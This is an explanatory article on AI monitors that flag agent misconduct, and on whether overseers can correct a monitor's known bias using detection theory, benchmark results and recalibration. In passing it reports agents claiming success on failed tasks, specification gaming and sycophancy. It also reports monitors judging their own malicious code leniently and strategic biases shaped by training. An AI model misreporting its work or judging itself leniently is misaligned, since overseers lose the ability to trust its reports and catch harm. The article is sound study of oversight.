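# Can overseers correct for an AI monitor's known bias toward or against raising alarms?

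## What does it mean for an AI monitor to be biased about raising alarms?

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines what another AI system does or writes, and reports on it. Companies now let AI agents (language models that carry out tasks through actions such as running commands and editing files) work for hours at a stretch. Nobody can read everything such an agent does, so a monitor reads it instead. It reports to an overseer, the person or organisation that decides what to investigate and suffers the consequences when a decision is wrong.

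Some monitors report a score, such as a probability of misconduct from 0 to 1. Others report only a flag, a yes-or-no alarm meant to prompt an investigation. Either kind may raise alarms more or less readily than its overseer would like, and the overseer may know about this bias. Someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy can correct for it by subtracting two kilos. It is less obvious whether an overseer can correct an alarm in the same way, because a flag has no number to subtract from.

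Monitors of this sort are already in use. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several paid plans have used it by default since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and a slower check then reasons about whatever the filter stopped. A flag blocks the action immediately, and the agent tries another approach. A human is asked to step in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

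### From score to flag

A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging harmless conduct, or miss harmful conduct by failing to flag it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 22 language models as monitors, measures both errors as rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

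A monitor raises an alarm when the evidence of harm reaches a certain threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a very simple design. After each turn of a conversation, a safety classifier estimates the probability that the conversation so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as that probability drops below a fixed value. Raising this value makes alarms more likely, so the monitor catches more harmful conversations but also interrupts more harmless ones. They use labelled examples to choose the value so that false alarms stay under a limit the operator sets in advance.

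Someone has to choose the limit in that procedure. Detection theory and decision theory provide a way to derive the threshold from how much harm the errors cause.

### Where the best threshold lies

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the monitor has seen. Let cF be the cost of a false alarm and cM the cost of a miss. An overseer who investigates runs a 1 − p chance of having bothered with a harmless case, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × cF. An overseer who lets the case pass faces an expected cost of p × cM. Investigating is cheaper when

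p × cM > (1 − p) × cF,

which rearranges to

p > cF / (cF + cM).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for machine classifiers in general, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it in the same form as above. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, and the overseer should investigate even cases that are almost certainly innocent. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

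The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, each measured against the alternative action. The cost of a false alarm is how much more it costs to investigate a harmless case than to leave it alone, and the cost of a miss is how much more it costs to leave a harmful case alone than to investigate it. Suppose an investigation always costs k and, if the case is harmful, always prevents a loss of L. Then cF is k, cM is L − k, and the threshold is k/L. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tests whether language models pass doubtful cases on to a human, uses a cost ratio of 4 and gets a threshold of 75% confidence, so the model should escalate once its chance of being wrong exceeds one in four.

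The same rule appears in other fields where people must act on uncertain signs. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to alerts in the centres where companies watch for cyberattacks, and adds a safety rule that very uncertain alerts should be escalated even if they fall slightly below the threshold. For those alerts, this amounts to giving a miss more weight than the formula did.

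The formula doesn't determine how much weight to give each kind of error. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction models, points out that the ratio of these weights is usually subjective and varies among clinicians and patients. Two doctors can read the same scan, agree that the chance of a tumour is 3%, and still disagree about whether to do a biopsy because they weigh a missed tumour against an unnecessary biopsy differently. More evidence about the patient's risk would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

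An AI monitor is biased, in the sense used here, when its threshold for raising an alarm, or the score it reports, differs from the one its overseer would choose on the same evidence. An eager monitor has a lower threshold than the overseer, and a reluctant monitor has a higher one. Bias in this sense doesn't imply prejudice or poor workmanship. A monitor's threshold comes from its training and instructions, and the monitor doesn't bear the consequences of false alarms or missed problems, so there is no particular reason to expect its threshold to match how a given overseer weighs those errors. Because overseers weigh them differently, the same monitor could be too reluctant for a hospital and too eager for a hobbyist.

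A monitor can also perform well on its own and still be biased. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic alarm and a human operator as one joint detector. Designers usually set the alarm to get the best detection and false alarm rates on its own. In their model, that setting does not give the best results for the alarm and operator together, partly because the operator's workload affects what happens after the alarm. A monitor's bias is measured against the overseer's threshold, which already has to account for effects like workload.

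### The same skill at three thresholds

A monitor's ability to tell harmful from harmless conduct is separate from how much evidence it needs to raise an alarm. Detection theory calls this ability sensitivity and writes it d′ ("d-prime"). In a simple model, the monitor reduces each case to a single number, the strength of the evidence that the conduct is harmful. Harmless cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful cases follow a curve of the same width centred on a higher value. The distance between the two centres is d′. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the monitor does no better than chance.

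Measuring sensitivity (d′) doesn't require seeing the curves. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains for human observers, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful cases caught, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. As long as the curves overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. According to Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, the best threshold depends on how far the curves overlap, the base rate, and the payoffs.

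Suppose a monitor with d′ = 2 watches an agent whose actions are harmful 1% of the time. The overseer considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and so wants to investigate whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. That threshold is at 1 on the evidence scale, halfway between the centres of the curves for harmless and harmful actions. Evidence at that point is equally likely from either kind of action, so the probability of harm stays at the base rate. An eager monitor raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds 0, and a reluctant one only when it exceeds 2.

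| | Overseer's threshold | Eager monitor | Reluctant monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the evidence scale | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful cases caught | 84% | 98% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Flags per 10,000 cases | 1,655 | 5,048 | 275 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 5% | 2% | 18% |
| Probability of harm in the weakest flagged case | 1% | 0.14% | 7% |
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms, that would justify the threshold | 99 | about 730 | about 13 |

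The monitor's skill is the same in all three columns: each pair of rates gives a d′ of 2, because the curves have not moved. But if an overseer simply acts on the flags, and weights each type of error by how serious it considers it, the weighted total of errors is about 65% higher with either biased monitor than with one that uses the overseer's own threshold.

Most of the monitor's flags are wrong because harmful cases are rare. Of 10,000 cases, 100 are harmful and 9,900 harmless. At the overseer's threshold, the monitor flags 84 of the harmful cases and about 16% of the harmless ones, or about 1,570, so only 5% of its flags are correct. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such systems.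 The share of correct flags on a benchmark can also be misleadingly high. Half of the 3,010 cases that Yang and colleagues use are harmful, which is a sensible way to measure the two error rates. But at that base rate, the same monitor at the same threshold would be correct in 84% of its flags, compared with 5% in the example above.

The 18% does not show that the reluctant monitor is better at detecting harm, since it flags only the most blatant cases and misses half of the harm. Accuracy is misleading in the same way. At a 1% base rate, the reluctant monitor classifies 97% of cases correctly, the overseer's threshold gives 84%, and the eager monitor manages about 50%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of how researchers evaluate language models that check other models' work. A single accuracy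 figure mixes how well the checker distinguishes good work from bad with how readily it flags errors. In the paper's experiments, one model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the work came with more detailed accounts of how it was done, while the models still caught nearly all the planted errors.

Real monitors seldom differ by threshold alone. In Anthropic's tests the quick filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With the slower check added, the figures were 0.4% and 17%. That looks like the eager monitor giving way to a reluctant one, and partly it is. But the formula puts d′ at roughly 2.9 for the filter and 3.6 for the whole pipeline, so the reasoning seems to have improved the monitor's eyesight as well as moving its line. ("Seems", because the miss rates rest on only 52 dangerous actions.)

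### What "correct for" can mean

An overseer who knows that a monitor is biased toward raising alarms might hope for any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest correction is to estimate how often the agent misbehaves overall. The eager monitor has flagged about half of all actions, which would be alarming if taken at face value. But an overseer who knows that this monitor flags 98% of harmful actions and 50% of harmless ones can work out that only about 1% of actions are harmful. This correction doesn't show whether any particular action was harmful.

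Or the overseer may want to estimate the probability that a particular action is harmful, given the monitor's evidence. Knowing the bias helps here too. An action flagged by the eager monitor has a 2% chance of being harmful on average, compared with 5% if the monitor used the overseer's own threshold. But that 2% is an average over very different cases. The evidence behind some of those flags supports a probability of about one in 730, and the evidence behind a few supports 80% or more.

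The most practical aim is for the overseer to investigate exactly the cases that an unbiased monitor using the overseer's threshold would have flagged. For this, the overseer only needs to know which side of its threshold each case falls on, not its exact probability. The eager monitor's 5,048 flags include all 1,655 cases the overseer would want to investigate, but a flag alone doesn't show which ones they are. The reluctant monitor leaves 1,380 of those cases unflagged, mixed in with the ones the overseer wouldn't want to investigate. Knowing the base rate, even to three decimal places, would not help the overseer pick out the cases it wants.

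### Fixed and strategic bias

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor has a fixed bias, meaning that its threshold for raising an alarm does not change with how the overseer reads its reports. A smoke detector hung too close to a toaster has this kind of bias, because it goes off at the same amount of smoke whether or not anyone responds.

A strategic bias adapts to how the overseer will read the monitor's reports, so as to get a particular response. An estate agent who expects buyers to haggle does something similar by adding to the asking price whatever they are likely to knock off. Training can produce such a bias without anything like a plot by the monitor. If developers reward a monitor each time one of its reports leads to an investigation, and overseers begin to discount its scores, training will favour higher scores.

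If a monitor's bias is fixed, the relationship between its evidence and its reports doesn't change when an overseer corrects for the bias, so an overseer who has measured that relationship can reinterpret every report accordingly. A monitor with a strategic bias changes its reports in response to the correction, and they may convey less information however well the overseer knows the bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) applies an economic model of advice to language models. In that model, an adviser that always wants an answer 0.12 higher than its listener does, on a scale from 0 to 1, can credibly tell the listener only which of two ranges contains the truth.

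## How biased are current AI monitors, and does the bias stay put?

Bias depends on the overseer's threshold as well as the monitor's, so no benchmark can report it directly. What researchers publish is miss rates and false alarm rates. Besides d′, those two numbers also reveal where a monitor's threshold lies. Detection theory usually measures the threshold from the point halfway between the curves for harmless and harmful cases, and calls the result the criterion, c:

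c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2,

where H is again the share of harmful cases caught and F the false alarm rate. A negative c means that the monitor flags more readily than it would at the halfway point, and a positive c means that it flags less readily. The eager monitor in the earlier table has a c of −1 and the reluctant one a c of +1.

A monitor with a c of zero can still be biased. Zero suited the overseer in that example, who considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An overseer with the same 1% base rate who considered a miss only ten times as bad would want a c of about 1.1, and would find that the same monitor raises far too many alarms. The criterion is still useful for comparing monitors, or one monitor under different conditions.

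### Which way monitors lean

For each request, Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes one response that misbehaves and one that doesn't. They mostly tested inexpensive models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Some models missed under 10% of the misbehaviour and others about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 across the 22 models. Differences in threshold would produce that pattern, but they can't fully explain the results, because GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did comparatively well on both measures and many models did badly on both.

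The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehaviour. Safety and permission violations include answering a harmful request or writing insecure code. Sycophancy and bias means abandoning a correct answer because a hint in the prompt favours a wrong one. Specification gaming means passing a test or satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Yang and colleagues give separate rates for each kind for four of the monitors, and the formula above converts those rates into the criterion, c. Each cell below shows the share of misbehaviour caught, the false alarm rate, and c.

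| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51%, 29%, c = +0.3 | 71%, 25%, c = +0.1 | 82%, 50%, c = −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99%, 47%, c = −1.1 | 67%, 21%, c = +0.2 | 90%, 65%, c = −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94%, 40%, c = −0.7 | 76%, 18%, c = +0.1 | 79%, 55%, c = −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86%, 52%, c = −0.6 | 51%, 14%, c = +0.5 | 62%, 47%, c = −0.1 |

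Qwen3-14B is about equally good at recognising safety violations (d′ of about 1.0) and sycophancy (about 1.1), but it flags half of the innocent responses in the safety-violation group and only a seventh of those in the sycophancy group. If an overseer measured its bias on safety violations, found that it flags too readily, and discounted all of its flags accordingly, the correction would go in the wrong direction for sycophancy.

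A monitor's detection rate alone doesn't measure its bias or how well it tells rogue runs from innocent ones. *StepShield* (2026), which tests ways of catching rogue agents, includes a simple pattern-matching guard that catches 86% of rogue runs and a language model judge that catches 95%. But the guard also flags 78% of innocent runs, compared with 5.6% for the judge, so its d′ is about 0.3 and the judge's is 3.3. The guard can barely tell the two kinds of run apart, and it catches most rogue runs only because it flags most runs of either kind. In that test set, where 8.1% of runs are rogue, 60% of the judge's alerts are correct, compared with 9% of the guard's.

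Models that grade whether an agent finished its task do a job closely related to monitoring, and most of them lean toward accepting the agent's work. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 runs in which AI agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. Accepting a failed run counts here as a miss, and rejecting a successful one counts as a false alarm.

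Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Among the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one, partly because 57% of the runs had failed, which gave the judges more chances to accept wrongly than to reject wrongly. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, accepted 11% of the failed runs and rejected 9% of the successful ones, so its two error rates were nearly equal. The bias is clearer among the weaker judges. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every successful run but also 54% of the failed ones. A few judges were biased toward rejection instead. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected 19% of the successful runs and accepted 13% of the failed ones.

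In the same results, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 89.7% of the runs correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 87.7%. By the formula, Sonnet scored lower because of its threshold rather than a lack of skill. It was at least as good as Opus at telling successes from failures (d′ of 2.8 against 2.6), but it needed more evidence to call a run a failure (c of +0.55 against +0.06). The difference matters more on a harder subset of 284 runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on, where Sonnet missed 55% of the failures and Opus missed 30%.

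Sun and colleagues also looked for the cause of the leniency. When they removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions but left the screenshots, 23% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge did. The judges were evidently relying on the agent's account of its work, and many of the hardest failures ended with the agent saying it had succeeded.

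More recent models behave rather differently when they watch agents live. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had five models supervise agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email to a customer, the supervisor could let the action through or step in and replace it with another, but it could step in only once per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. All five supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so the differences between their thresholds show mainly in how often they stepped in on the 25 successful ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash in two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol in three each, and GPT-6 Luna in eight.

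Those figures are imprecise, because with 25 runs a single intervention moves the rate by four percentage points. A supervisor can also step in on a failing run without spotting the mistake. The interventions raised the agents' success rate on those runs by 31 to 46 points, depending on the supervisor, so many of them didn't fix the problem. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on whether it is counted per run or per action. On average, a run gave the supervisor 17 opportunities to step in. If GPT-6 Luna's false alarms were spread evenly over them, its 32% per run would come to about 2% per action. A monitor that seems restrained when tested on single actions could therefore still interrupt a third of long jobs.

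Most AI judges of finished tasks are lenient, and most monitors for safety violations raise alarms too readily, but both groups have exceptions. An overseer who has not measured a monitor therefore has no good reason to assume which way it is biased.

### What moves the threshold

Rewording a monitor's instructions can be enough to move its threshold. Yang and colleagues ran the four monitors in the table with three prompts: a request for only a yes or no, a request that also required quotations as evidence, and a prompt that began with a few labelled examples. Requiring quotations made Gemini 2.5 Flash raise more alarms. The share of misbehaviour it caught rose from 85% to 93%, and its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Its d′ slipped from 1.4 to 1.3 while c fell from −0.3 to −0.8, so nearly all of the change was in the threshold. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence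 encourages monitors to over-interpret whatever is easy to quote.

The same prompt change can also push two models in opposite directions. When given labelled examples, GPT-4o-mini raised alarms more readily (its false alarm rate rose from 32% to 48% and its miss rate halved), while DeepSeek-V3 raised them less readily (its false alarm rate fell from 41% to 35% and its miss rate rose from 17% to 22%). Sometimes a prompt change does improve the monitor's skill. When Qwen3-14B had to give evidence, it missed less misbehaviour and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

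Training moves the threshold much further, including on material outside the training data. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to recognise insecure code, which cut its misses on such code from 15% to 0.3% and its false alarms from 40% to 3%. On specification gaming in code, the original model caught 57% of cases with 47% false alarms, little better than guessing. The version trained on insecure code caught 10% with 1% false alarms, a shift that testing only on insecure code would not have revealed. A third version, trained on sycophantic answers to questions, caught 85% with 79% false alarms. The values of c for the three versions on this test were about 0, +1.8 and −0.9, respectively.

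Both of those changes are deliberate, so an overseer could make it a rule to measure the threshold again after each one. A more awkward problem is that the threshold also moves when the material the monitor reads changes, even if nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

Chen and colleagues tested how a monitor's judgments change with the account that accompanies the work. The monitors checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service. In half of the cases, the recommended restaurant broke exactly one requirement. The monitors also saw real customer reviews, which always included one that exposed the error. Only the accompanying account varied. It was either absent, a four-step summary, a walk-through of every requirement, or the walk-through plus an assurance that the author had double-checked the crucial requirement. Five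 models judged 19 such tasks three times under every condition, which produced 4,551 usable judgments. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct work to rejecting 96%.

The models caught 99.3% of the errors with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one, so a confident account did not make them miss more errors, which had been the worry beforehand. But false alarms, averaged over the models, rose from 39% to 60%, and c fell from −0.9 to −1.6. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for most of this change. False alarms rose from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, increases too small to distinguish from no effect with 19 tasks.

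The monitors' stated reasons explain part of the shift. In about 60% of false alarms, those reasons included being unable to tell which restaurant a review was about. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, that objection disappeared and false alarms fell, from 96% to 65% for the worst-affected model. That model still rejected far more correct work with the most elaborate account than with none (65% against 25%). It seems to have treated any claim it could not confirm as a fault. Its average confidence was nearly the same when it rejected correct work (94.4 out of 100) as when it accepted it (94.9).

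Whether the shift is bad depends on how much worse the overseer considers a miss than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the detailed account is worth its extra false alarms only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Many overseers of AI agents would weigh misses that heavily. The experiment is less informative about sensitivity, because the monitors caught nearly everything, which left little room for detection to improve and made estimates of d′ fragile. Errors that are harder to find might have produced a different result.

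The OSReward tests give some reason to think so, because there the agent's account of its own work made judges too lenient, whereas here it made monitors too strict. The difference may arise because Chen and colleagues' monitors could easily see the contrary evidence and were told to verify claims against it, while the OSReward judges had to notice a failure in a handful of screenshots. A detailed account may prompt a monitor or judge to check the evidence when that is easy, but to rely on the account instead when checking is hard. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

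A monitor's own recent work can also shift its bias. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open-weight models to look for errors in worked solutions to mathematics problems. In some trials, the model's context already contained an exchange in which it had checked and then repaired a different solution. In control trials, the context contained an exchange of the same length that was unrelated to checking. The problem to be judged was identical, character for character, in both.

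When the earlier check and repair were in view, the models raised fewer false alarms in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings, by between 2.8 and 11.5 percentage points. On the model that allowed a clean test, an earlier exchange in which it had found an error made it even more lenient, so the drop does not seem to come from the model repeating an earlier verdict of "correct". On another model, the earlier exchange lowered false alarms by about 3.6 points, while an explicit instruction to be lenient lowered them by 1.8 points, too little to rule out no effect.

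Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran the same conditions on 929 solutions that did contain errors, to test whether the models had become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones or just more lenient. The criterion moved toward leniency in all 15 combinations, and in 13 of them the shift remained significant after correction for the number of tests. No change in d′ remained significant, but the design was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in the criterion, so it could have missed a small improvement. With the main wording, the share of errors caught fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

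In this case the leniency was mostly helpful. One of the models had been flagging 69% of correct solutions, and 41 of the 50 flags the researchers read were wrong. The same shift would have made a monitor worse if it was already too reluctant to raise alarms. The effect is modest compared with the one Chen and colleagues found. For the model with the 69% rate, c went from about −1.2 to −1.0. The effect persisted when two of the models could reason before answering, though false alarms were then rare to begin with. Another model, which the researchers had excluded in advance because its false alarm rate hardly responded to instructions, moved slightly in the opposite direction.

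A monitor's measured bias seems to hold as long as the model, its instructions, the kind of case and the context all stay the same. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri reran two of their conditions on the same frozen inputs three months later, one false alarm rate was identical and the other matched to five decimal places. In real use, though, the kind of case and the context change all the time. An agent starts writing longer explanations, or a monitor reaches its fortieth case in one session, and the overseer keeps correcting for a bias the monitor no longer has.

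### Misses that nobody counts

Overseers can keep measuring the monitor's bias while it is in use, but ordinary use gives them only part of the data they need. An overseer who investigates every flag soon learns how many were false alarms, but not how many harmful actions the monitor missed, because those look the same as harmless ones and nobody investigates them.

Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. Suppose an algorithm searches patient records for recurrent cancer, and doctors check only the records it flags. They can work out how many of the flagged records are correct, but not how many cases the algorithm missed. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking every flagged record and a random sample of the rest, then scaling up the sample's results to estimate the number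 of missed cases.

In the earlier example, the reluctant monitor flags 275 of 10,000 actions, and 50 of those 275 are harmful. Another 50 harmful actions are among the 9,725 it did not flag. An overseer who investigates only the flagged actions will record 50 harmful actions caught and none missed, so the monitor will appear to detect every harmful action.

Suppose the overseer also reviews 1,000 of the 9,725 unflagged actions, chosen at random, and finds five harmful ones, which is about what it should expect. Each of the five represents about 9.7 harmful actions among all the unflagged ones (9,725 / 1,000), so the overseer estimates that the monitor missed about 49. The estimated detection rate is then 50 / (50 + 49), or 51%, very close to the true 50%. Without scaling up the five, the overseer would calculate 50 / 55, or 91%, which is too high because it reviewed every flagged action but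 only about a tenth of the others. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, the unscaled calculation overstated the share of cases caught by 13 percentage points on average, and the scaled one was nearly free of bias.

An overseer who skips this step is likely to make the monitor worse. False alarms are visible and annoying, so whoever tunes the monitor will want to raise its threshold. Each increase removes some false alarms but also adds missed problems, which never enter the record. The monitor appears to improve because a larger share of its flags are correct, and the overseer has no other numbers to judge it by. The leniency that Mazaheri and Mazaheri observed would also look like an improvement, and they warn against judging a checker by its flagged items alone.

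In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small language model mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn postings offered remote work. It wrongly marked fewer than 1% of the other postings, so anyone who checked only a sample of the postings it marked would have been reassured. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found. The model tended to catch short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long advertisements are usually for better-paid jobs. If AI monitors similarly overlook a single bad step in a long record, their misses could be concentrated in the longest and most consequential tasks, and even a correct count of misses would then understate the damage.

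Random review takes a lot of reading because most of the sampled actions are harmless. In the example above, the overseer reads 1,000 files to find about five misses, so few that the estimate depends heavily on luck. Most of the time the sample would contain between two and nine misses, which would put the estimated detection rate anywhere from 36% to 72%. A review of only 300 unflagged actions would find no misses about one time in five, even though the monitor misses half of the harm. By Tang and colleagues' formula for such cases, finding no misses in 300 actions would still be compatible with around 115 misses overall, and so with a detection rate as low as 30%.

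Estimates from real data also vary widely. Tang and colleagues tested their method on 2,503 breast cancer patients for whom they already knew whether the cancer had recurred. The algorithm had caught 63% of the recurrences within three years. When they repeatedly drew random samples of 125 unflagged charts, their estimates of that percentage ranged from about 45% to 87%.

An overseer can learn somewhat more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among actions that fell just short of a flag, as long as it records each action's chance of selection. Tang and colleagues found only small gains from this, and no consistent ones in the cancer data. It is also wise to mix flagged and unflagged files and hide from reviewers which files were flagged. Farahat found only suggestive evidence that seeing irrelevant information shifts people's readings.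 A reader was more inclined to classify well-paid jobs as remote when the salary was visible than when it was hidden.

With planted test cases, the overseer doesn't have to search for harmful actions. It slips in actions it knows to be harmful and counts how many the monitor flags. A hundred planted cases give a far better estimate of the miss rate than a hundred random reviews, and the overseer can repeat the test every week to see whether the threshold has moved. Chen and colleagues recommend adding some known-good work, which gives the false alarm rate at the same time.

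Planted cases may not resemble real ones, and any monitor will look accurate on a set of blatant violations. A subtler problem also arises when models check their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes, varying only where in the conversation the action appeared. Models often gave an action a better rating when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a fresh conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Simply telling the model that it had written the code made little difference.

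Here the monitor's threshold shifted and its sensitivity also fell, because the ratings of bad code rose more than those of good code. A monitor shown one working and one broken piece of code would rate the working one higher 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but 89% of the time when it had just written the code in the same turn. In the bell-curve model, d′ fell from about 3.3 to 1.7, and adjusting the threshold could not reverse that loss.

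When Khullar and colleagues inserted code by another model into the same position in the conversation, the figure went back to 99%, so a developer testing with ready-made examples would have missed the problem and concluded that the monitor was nearly perfect. Putting the action into a fresh conversation largely avoids it. For monitors that share a context with the agent they watch, the test cases have to include actions that the model itself has just produced.

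## What can be undone when the bias is fixed and known?

If an overseer has measured a monitor's bias, including its unseen misses, and the bias doesn't change, how much that knowledge helps depends on what the monitor reports. The bias is easiest to correct when the monitor reports a score.

### Scores

Corrections to a probability are simplest in terms of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and adding a constant to it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If a monitor biased toward raising alarms always reports odds ten times too high, it will report 10 to 99, or 9.2%, when the evidence supports 1%. An overseer who knows this can divide the reported odds by ten to recover the 1%. Investigating every case with a corrected score above 1% selects the same cases as investigating every case with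 an uncorrected score above 9.2%, so the overseer can also just use the higher threshold.

A monitor can pick up this kind of bias from its training data without anyone intending it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is harmful, given the evidence, are the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. A monitor trained on a set in which half the cases are harmful learns prior odds of 1 to 1. If only 1% of real cases are harmful, the prior odds should be 1 to 99, so the odds behind every score are 99 times too high, and overseers can correct them by dividing by 99.

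Some monitors also exaggerate in both directions, with scores too close to 0 for harmless conduct and too close to 1 for harmful conduct. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses a correction that handles both problems:

corrected log-odds = γ × reported log-odds + log δ.

Here δ shifts all the scores and γ stretches or compresses them. Setting γ = 1 and δ = 1/10 corrects the monitor whose odds are ten times too high.

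An overseer can estimate the two numbers from labelled cases. If it knows only the total number of harmful cases, it can still find a shift by choosing the constant that makes the corrected probabilities add up to that total. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman, 2021) studies this method, which election analysts use to make predictions about individual voters match a state's actual turnout. The method closely approximates the exact Bayesian answer and works best when the total covers many predictions and the true probabilities cluster around 0.5. Probabilities in monitoring are mostly near zero, so the approximation may be worse there.

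An overseer can undo any known distortion that is strictly increasing, meaning that stronger evidence always gets a higher score, because each reported score then corresponds to exactly one original score. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting stand-in measurements, proves that a strictly increasing change preserves the ranking of cases, and therefore the probability that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one. For the same reason, recalibration can't fix a monitor's poor ranking. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes the same point about picking the best of several answers by score, where recalibration can't change which answer wins unless two answers are tied.

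### Where scores run together

Ties are where inversion fails. If the monitor gives two cases the same score, any correction will give them the same corrected score.

Rounding gives cases with different probabilities the same score, and how much this matters depends on which way the monitor is biased. Suppose scores are rounded to whole percentages and the overseer wants to investigate every case with a true probability above 1%. The eager monitor, whose odds are ten times too high, reports 9% for cases whose true probability is between about 0.9% and 1.0%, so its scores are very fine-grained near the overseer's threshold. It reports 100% for every case above about 95%, but the overseer would investigate all of those anyway. A reluctant monitor whose odds are ten times too low reports 0% for every case with a true probability below about 4.8%. Because those cases all have the same score,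 no correction can separate the ones above 1% from the ones below.

Language models also produce tied scores without any rounding rule. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer test questions and state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. An overseer could therefore read its "100" as 79% and be correct on average. But those cases would all still share one score, so the overseer couldn't use it to tell the right answers among them from the wrong ones. When the models were asked to use a range of 60 to 100 instead, their scores still clustered near the top.

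These models are rating their own answers, which isn't quite what a monitor does, but models that judge other models' work show the same pattern. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tests ways of grading research-level mathematics, two Qwen3 models gave most solutions close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across much of the scale.

Newer models also differ in this respect. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models how confident they were in their answers to research questions. GPT-5.6-sol rated nearly all its answers between 90 and 100, with an average of about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. In one condition, Claude Fable 5 was right in 95% of the 97 answers it rated between 90 and 100 and 65% of the 20 it rated between 80 and 89. An overseer could therefore use Fable's scores to identify answers that are more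 likely to be wrong.

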